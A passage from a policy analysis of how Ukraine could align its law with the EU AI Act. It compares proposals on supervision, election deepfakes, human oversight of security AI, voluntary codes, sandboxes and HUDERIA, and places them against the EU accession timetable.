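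Avdieieva also argues that bodies under political influence should not appoint the commission's members. The Coordination Council that Petriv and Spesyvtseva propose as a form of their ethics body would not meet this condition, since it would consist mainly of officials. It would adopt recommendations for using AI safely in the public sector. Petriv and Spesyvtseva give it no power to investigate a complaint or stop a system, so it could not act as an oversight body even if its members were independent.

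### Deepfakes in political campaigns

Petriv and Spesyvtseva recommend amending the Electoral Code so that campaigns must disclose their use of AI or deepfakes. They say Texas and Virginia have laws against manipulating public opinion, but their Texas examples are about sexual images of minors, and they describe the Virginia law once as a measure against fraud and once as a ban on altered sexual images. They do not cite Texas's 2019 law on election deepfakes.

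They could have taken the idea from the AI Act, which since August 2026 has required anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. That rule would cover a party or an advertising agency, but not a supporter who posts a fake video in a purely private capacity. The Act also requires disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

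The paper's wording is broader. If campaigns had to disclose every use of AI, a party would have to label a leaflet that its press officer drafted with a chatbot and then rewrote. Voters could soon stop noticing such labels. A rule limited to realistic fake images, audio and video would stay closer to the Act. The Electoral Code could also add a fast procedure for complaints, because a fine imposed months later does little about a fake recording that appears two days before a vote.

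### Remedies that go beyond the Act

Three of the authors' proposals mainly concern security bodies, and Ukraine could join the EU without adopting any of them. The first is a legal principle that a "human makes the final decision", with a ban on full autonomy in critical scenarios. It would cover automated threat detection, identity checks at the border and the analysis of cyber risks. The authors would also require simulation tests and a log of AI systems' decisions.

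The Act's rule on human oversight is less strict. The people overseeing a high-risk system do not have to approve each result, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A state can waive this requirement for border control or law enforcement. The Act also excludes purely military and national security systems, so a Ukrainian rule could protect people where EU law does not.

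It is hard to decide what counts as critical. A border guard can look at a traveller's face before refusing entry, but a program that blocks an attack on a power company's network may have to act before anyone has read the alert. Petriv and Spesyvtseva note that the Pentagon keeps a person involved only where this does not conflict with operational needs. A workable Ukrainian rule would probably let software take quick, reversible steps, such as isolating a computer, but require a human to make decisions about people.

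Official policy is moving towards softer measures. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine has drafted a plan for a working group on ethics and law to develop recommendations for defence AI by December 2027. In its April 2026 guidance, summarised by Morrison Foerster, the ministry tells organisations to judge AI systems by how autonomous they are. Neither document would make human approval a legal requirement.

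The second proposal is the Coordination Council. The Research Service also wants a single coordinating centre for AI, but combined with independent supervision of personal data and separate powers for sector regulators. The security mandate is the authors' own addition.

The third is the Ukrainian version of the NIST risk management framework, which has practical value. The authors note that its supplement on generative AI covers 12 risks and proposes more than 200 actions, far more detail than Ukrainian agencies have now. But following it does not prove compliance with the Act. A provider gains a legal presumption of conformity by following European harmonised standards, which are technical specifications the EU has approved for that purpose. If Ukraine made the American framework a condition of state contracts, as the authors suggest, suppliers might have to redo some paperwork for the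 EU market. The ministry could reduce this risk by publishing a table that pairs each NIST action with the matching European requirement.

### What other analyses add

The Karazin University study, *Адаптація законодавства України до норм EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hura, 2025), compares Ukrainian law with the Act's seven main requirements for high-risk systems, a comparison Petriv and Spesyvtseva leave out. Five of the requirements have no Ukrainian equivalent: risk management, technical documentation, logging, information for users and human oversight. The other two have partial equivalents. The personal data law has some provisions on data but none on whether training data is representative, and the cybersecurity law sets general security requirements but none for an AI system's accuracy.

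| Subject | Petriv and Spesyvtseva | Hura | Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The state's main task | Amend civil and criminal law | One of several rules to update |
| Personal data | Add rules for AI | Treats bill 8153 as a step forward | Finish the reform before the AI law or alongside it |
| Supervision | Ethics body and Coordination Council | One authority with growing powers | Coordinating centre, data authority and sector regulators |
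| Conformity assessment | No Ukrainian body proposed | Ukraine lacks the necessary bodies | Link it to assessments of data protection and rights |
| Copyright | Covers output and training data | Not covered | Not covered |
| Political deepfakes | Compulsory disclosure | Not covered | Not covered |

Hura considers the most serious gap to be the lack of a Ukrainian authority with the mandate, resources and expertise to supervise AI systems, investigate breaches and impose penalties. Filling this gap is a better starting point for harmonisation than liability, because the Act's duties will apply on accession but Ukraine will have to provide the inspectors. The working group on the AI law discussed a future regulator in June 2026, according to sud.ua.

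Hura also finds that Ukraine lacks bodies to assess high-risk systems before sale. This matters less, since most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products. A Ukrainian body also could not approve products for the EU market before accession without an agreement between Ukraine and the EU. But self-assessment makes market surveillance more important, because a false declaration may go unnoticed unless an authority checks it.

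Hura and the Research Service disagree about who should check compliance. Hura prefers one authority that would begin with monitoring and advice and gradually take on enforcement. This is a compromise between the digital ministry's business-friendly approach and human rights groups' demand for a strong regulator from the start, which the groups see as protection against industry influence. The Research Service would put an independent data protection authority in charge of overseeing biometrics, profiling and automated decisions, and warns that an AI authority should not take over that body's functions.

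Poland's bill would create a new commission to regulate AI, while Denmark gave the job to its digital agency, data protection authority and court administration in May 2025, according to an earlier study by the Research Service. Ukraine would find it hard to copy Denmark until it has an independent data protection authority. A single AI regulator could start sooner, but it would have to handle questions about face recognition and profiling under a data law from 2010.

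## When Ukraine should align, and by what steps

The choice of a regulator depends partly on how soon Ukraine will need one. Petriv and Spesyvtseva argue that Ukraine should start aligning its law voluntarily now, because the AI Act will apply automatically once the country joins the EU. They make this argument most directly about sandboxes, which Ukraine does not have to open by the EU's deadline but would have to open as a member.

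"Automatically" is slightly too strong, because accession treaties often give new members extra time to comply with particular laws. But Ukraine would have to negotiate any delay and could not count on getting it.

### How voluntary the choice is

Petriv also cites the Association Agreement, in which Ukraine undertook to bring its law gradually closer to EU law, chiefly to the acts listed in the annexes. The two sides can update those lists, but the agreement is older than the AI Act. It therefore supports alignment in general but does not by itself oblige Ukraine to adopt the Act.

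The accession process provides a stronger argument, and the authors overlook evidence for it in a document they cite. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024) describes an April 2024 meeting at which EU officials explained how Ukraine and Moldova should adopt EU digital law. The officials said Ukraine should not leave AI unregulated until accession. They wanted it to write the Act's rules into national law early and have a supervisory body ready by the day it joins. They set no dates for individual provisions.

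They also said that the AI Convention could not replace the Act. The White Paper adds that Ukraine should not fill the gaps left by postponed provisions with similar rules from other countries, because this could complicate later alignment. Both points count against parts of the 2025 paper, which derives the duty to legislate from the Convention and borrows several instruments from the United States. A voluntary American standard would do little harm, but making it compulsory for state suppliers in place of the Act's rules on risk would go against the White Paper's advice.

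The commitment has become more formal since Petriv and Spesyvtseva wrote. In March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine accession conditions that include harmonising its law with European AI standards, according to sud.ua. In April Ukraine approved a national programme that provides for a separate AI law. Ukraine is still legally free to delay, but doing so now counts against it in the accession talks.

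### The accession timetable

The EU divides accession talks into chapters, one for each policy area, and groups most of them into six clusters. All member states must agree before a cluster opens or a chapter closes. The EU opened the clusters on the internal market and on competitiveness and inclusive growth on 13 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). The competitiveness cluster covers digital transformation, according to The Brussels Times' *Ukraine's EU accession clears new hurdle as trade and policy talks launched* (2026), so the AI Act belongs there.

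Four of the six clusters are now open, and DSnews.ua reported in November that the other two might open in December. Ukraine hopes to close seven chapters provisionally in the first half of 2027, according to h.ua's *Україна хоче відкрити всі переговорні кластери з ЄС до кінця 2026 року* (2026). It has closed none so far, and h.ua reported that it must first meet interim conditions on the courts, fundamental rights and corruption. Even a flawless AI law would therefore not be enough on its own to close the digital chapter.

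The European Commission assessed Ukraine again on 4 November, in the reports accompanying its *2026 Enlargement Package shows that reform commitment delivers progress towards EU membership* (2026). According to 24 Канал's *Курс на 2028-й рік* (2026), the Commission recognised progress in digitalisation but found reform too slow to finish the talks by 2028. Digitalisation also covers areas other than AI, such as online public services, so the praise is weak evidence of alignment with the Act.

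Ukraine aims to finish the talks in 2027–2028 or sooner. Every member state must then ratify an accession treaty. Croatia, the last country to join, became a member two years after its talks ended. At that pace, Ukraine could join around 2030 if it finished in 2028. The *EU Accession Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a Kyiv research centre, lists political obstacles that could delay this, including France's 2027 presidential election and a dispute over the EU's next long-term budget.

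This timetable leaves little time for the government's original plan. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine still intended to foster self-regulation until 2027 and put EU standards on AI into law by 2030. If Ukraine joined in 2030, a law passed that year would give the supervisory body no time to gain experience before accession, though it would be early enough if accession slipped to 2035. Ukraine does not control the accession date, so it has good reason to follow the authors' advice and start early.

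### Self-regulation

Ukraine began with voluntary rules. The *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Ethical and Responsible Use* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2024) contains eight principles, each with examples of measures a company may take. Most of the principles have some counterpart in EU law.

| Principle | Example of a measure in the Code | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Assess effects on human rights throughout a system's life | Risk management for high-risk systems |
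| Safety and robustness | Record security incidents and fix the weaknesses | Accuracy and cybersecurity of high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data protection | Tell people about automated decisions and the possibility of human review | The GDPR |
| Equity and fairness | Train systems on data that reflects the population | Data rules for high-risk systems |
| Transparency | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Disclosure by chatbots |
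| Human oversight and monitoring | Name the people who oversee a system | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Awareness building and leadership | Support public education on AI | AI literacy, but only for a firm's own staff |
| Intellectual property | Respond to complaints from rights holders | Copyright policy for general-purpose models |

The Code's definition of an AI system closely follows the Act's, which helps companies prepare. But the Code measures risk with an OECD framework rather than the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so a company could follow the Code without learning that its recruitment tool is high-risk in the EU.

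The compliance test is also easy to pass. In the initial phase, a company complies if it puts at least one example of the principles into practice and describes it in a report. Read literally, this means a company could pass by training its staff in data protection, without testing any product for bias.

On 30 June 2025, 14 companies signed a memorandum to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Thirteen of them had signed the Code the previous December. Fourteen is about 6% of the roughly 240 companies in Ukraine's AI sector. CEDEM, which helped start the scheme, and the IT Ukraine Association, which represents the industry, serve as the joint secretariat and monitor compliance.

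Companies must report at least once a year, but accounts differ on who receives the reports. The Code provides for reports "among Signatory Companies" and separate public material, such as blog posts. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ethics and responsibility* (2025), companies report to the secretariat, while the IT Ukraine Association said they must report publicly. The companies agreed on a report template before signing the memorandum.

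It is unclear whether they have used it. In June 2026 the ministry reviewed the self-regulation stage and listed the 14 companies among its achievements, but mentioned no reports, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* (2026). The memorandum was less than a year old, so the omission does not show that anyone missed a deadline. But the government was moving on to legislation without citing evidence that the voluntary stage had changed any product.

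Oleksandr Krakovetsky, chief executive of the software company DevRain, told Mezha that the companies had signed a declaration without legal force and had not really created an organisation. He also objected that ethics has no clear, universal criteria. For example, is it unethical to use a model whose developer is being sued by copyright holders, or to automate banner design if designers lose their jobs? He added that following all the principles would make any real project too long and expensive.

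The Code's text supports Krakovetsky on criteria but not on cost. Companies choose their own measures and at first need only one example, so complying costs little. A stricter test would strengthen the objection about cost.

Companies that signed see practical benefits. Volodymyr Kubytskyi, head of AI at MacPaw, told Komersant Ukrainian that firms can use this period to adapt their internal policies to future law. Oleksiy Skrypka, founder of EVE.calls, told Mezha that people can be harmed without a formal violation, for instance when CV-screening software repeats a company's past biases. These are good reasons to have some rules before a law exists, but they do not explain how anyone would catch a signatory that ignored the rules.

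Krakovetsky prefers self-assessment for low-risk systems and independent certification for those that affect people's lives and safety. This could be stricter than the Act, which relies largely on self-assessment. Petriv and Spesyvtseva call the voluntary documents guidelines and do not see them as a substitute for binding law either.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox gives outside experts a chance to examine a product, which the Code does not require. Petriv and Spesyvtseva concentrate on the Act's rules for using personal data in sandboxes. Suppose a Kharkiv start-up wants to train a tumour-detection system on scans that hospitals made to treat patients. EU data protection law normally restricts such a change of purpose. In a sandbox, the Act allows it under certain conditions:

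- The system must serve a substantial public interest, such as health.
- The start-up must be able to detect high risks to the patients' rights.
- It must keep the scans in a separate environment that only authorised people can enter, and delete them afterwards.
- The authority's website must carry a short summary of the project.

The authors say their list is incomplete, and it omits two safeguards that matter to patients. The start-up may use personal data only where anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and the work must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used.

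Ukraine already has a sandbox for AI and blockchain products. *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026) describes it as an experimental project under the digital ministry. In one year the sandbox received 90 applications, and 23 experts helped audit 15 AI products, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026).

The Ukrainian sandbox can advise companies but cannot bind regulators in EU member states, so Petriv and Spesyvtseva overstate its legal effect when they present it as a way for Ukraine to take part in implementing the Act. In a member state, a company can use the authority's final report as evidence that it complies with the Act. If the company follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for breaching the Act during the tests. Ukraine also still needs clear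 legal rules on personal data and testing in sandboxes, as Petriv and Spesyvtseva recognise.

Ukraine had a pilot sandbox running before the EU AI Act's deadline for member states to have one, which is now 2 August 2027. The White Paper also presents the sandbox as a way to prepare the state for future supervision. Fifteen audits are useful practice, but limited experience for a body that may have to supervise the whole sector.

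### HUDERIA

The White Paper puts a human rights impact assessment before the sandbox because the assessment helps decide which products to admit. Petriv and Spesyvtseva recommend basing Ukraine's approach on HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their summary of the method covers identifying risks, assessing their impact and management, reducing harm and evaluating the system. It omits consultation with the people a system may affect, one of the four main parts of the method that the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024.

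A company using HUDERIA to assess a CV-ranking tool would first ask which rights the tool could affect, such as equal access to work. It would consult job applicants, then judge how serious a wrongful rejection would be, how many people it could affect and whether it could be corrected. Finally, it would plan changes, such as having a person review rejected applications.

The company could not determine its duties under the Act from the result. The White Paper envisages ratings of low, medium or high impact, while the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. A company might reasonably give a medium rating to a tool that the Act classifies as high-risk.

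HUDERIA is closer to the Act's requirement that public bodies and some companies assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Ukrainian ministries could start with these assessments, since the digital ministry has already held workshops on HUDERIA.

### The binding law

The White Paper proposed that Ukraine spend two to three years preparing companies and officials with voluntary tools, then adopt a law based on the Act. The ministry also proposed to start drafting the law as soon as the EU adopted the Act. The EU did so in June 2024, the month the White Paper appeared, but the working group on the Ukrainian bill first met two years later. The plan did not oblige the ministry to move faster, because a notice in the consultation version of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*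 (2024) describes it as analytical material and not a formal policy document.

In the meantime, the Commission made Ukraine an observer on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. At its first high-level meeting in October 2025, Ukraine said it needed support for its sandbox and regulatory institutions (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Ukraine joins the European AI Board*, 2025). Observer status does not change Ukraine's legal obligations, but it lets Ukrainian officials hear how member states interpret the rules before Ukraine writes its own.

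The working group has more than 100 members, including MPs, officials, civil society organisations and foreign experts. At a meeting in June 2026 it discussed the need for a law and the bill's concept and structure, which suggests that there was no full draft. That meeting appears to be the latest public step.

Even if the ministry meets its end-of-December deadline for sending a bill to the Cabinet, the Cabinet must then approve it, parliament must pass it (normally in two readings), and the president must sign it. Parliament still has not passed the data protection bill from 2022.

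### The dispute over pace

Stanislav Yukhymenko, who estimated the sector's compliance costs, considers alignment inevitable and sees only its timing as an open question. According to European Pravda's summary of his argument, introducing strict rules too early could stifle a growing industry, while ignoring European standards would block access to the EU market. He saw the EU's delays as a chance for Ukraine to prepare without rushing. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine similarly defends its gradual approach by warning that "drastic moves" could slow the sector's development.

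The White Paper gives a more specific reason for caution. If the state cannot trace companies that break the rules, it cannot fine them or ban their products, so early duties would mostly go unenforced. The EU postponed its own high-risk rules partly because national authorities were not ready. Ukraine therefore has reason to set up its authority early, even if the duties start later.

Ukrainian exporters can comply with the Act to reach the EU market whether or not Ukraine has its own AI law. Delaying that law would do more harm to people in Ukraine, who would go without its protection, and to the accession talks than to exporters.

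Others question whether the European rules suit Ukraine at all. In August 2026 the business news site Status reported an expert's argument that the rules were designed for peaceful uses of AI and do not account for war. This argument is weak for purely military systems, which the Act excludes. Kozhukhar and Petrenko explain that the Ukrainian approach also excludes defence because restrictions would put the country at a disadvantage against Russia.

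In a country under attack, the objection is stronger for civilian systems such as software that protects the power grid. The Act lets authorities allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security. But that exception is temporary, and Ukraine has been under martial law since 2022. A Ukrainian law would need to specify who can use such an exception and for how long.

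Petriv and Spesyvtseva's combined approach, with its voluntary standards and targeted laws, would let Ukraine act before it has a complete AI law. But they give no dates and do not say which parts of the binding framework should come first.

The EU's position in April 2024 suggests an order for Ukraine's steps. Ukraine could first pass a law that adopts the Act's definitions and creates the supervisory authority, with later start dates for the more expensive duties. The bans and the disclosure rule for chatbots could apply early because they would cost most companies little. The duties for high-risk systems could start no earlier than they do in the EU, which would address Yukhymenko's concern about haste. Meanwhile, Parliament could amend the Electoral Code to require disclosure of deepfakes in campaigns, since that change does not depend on a new AI regulator.
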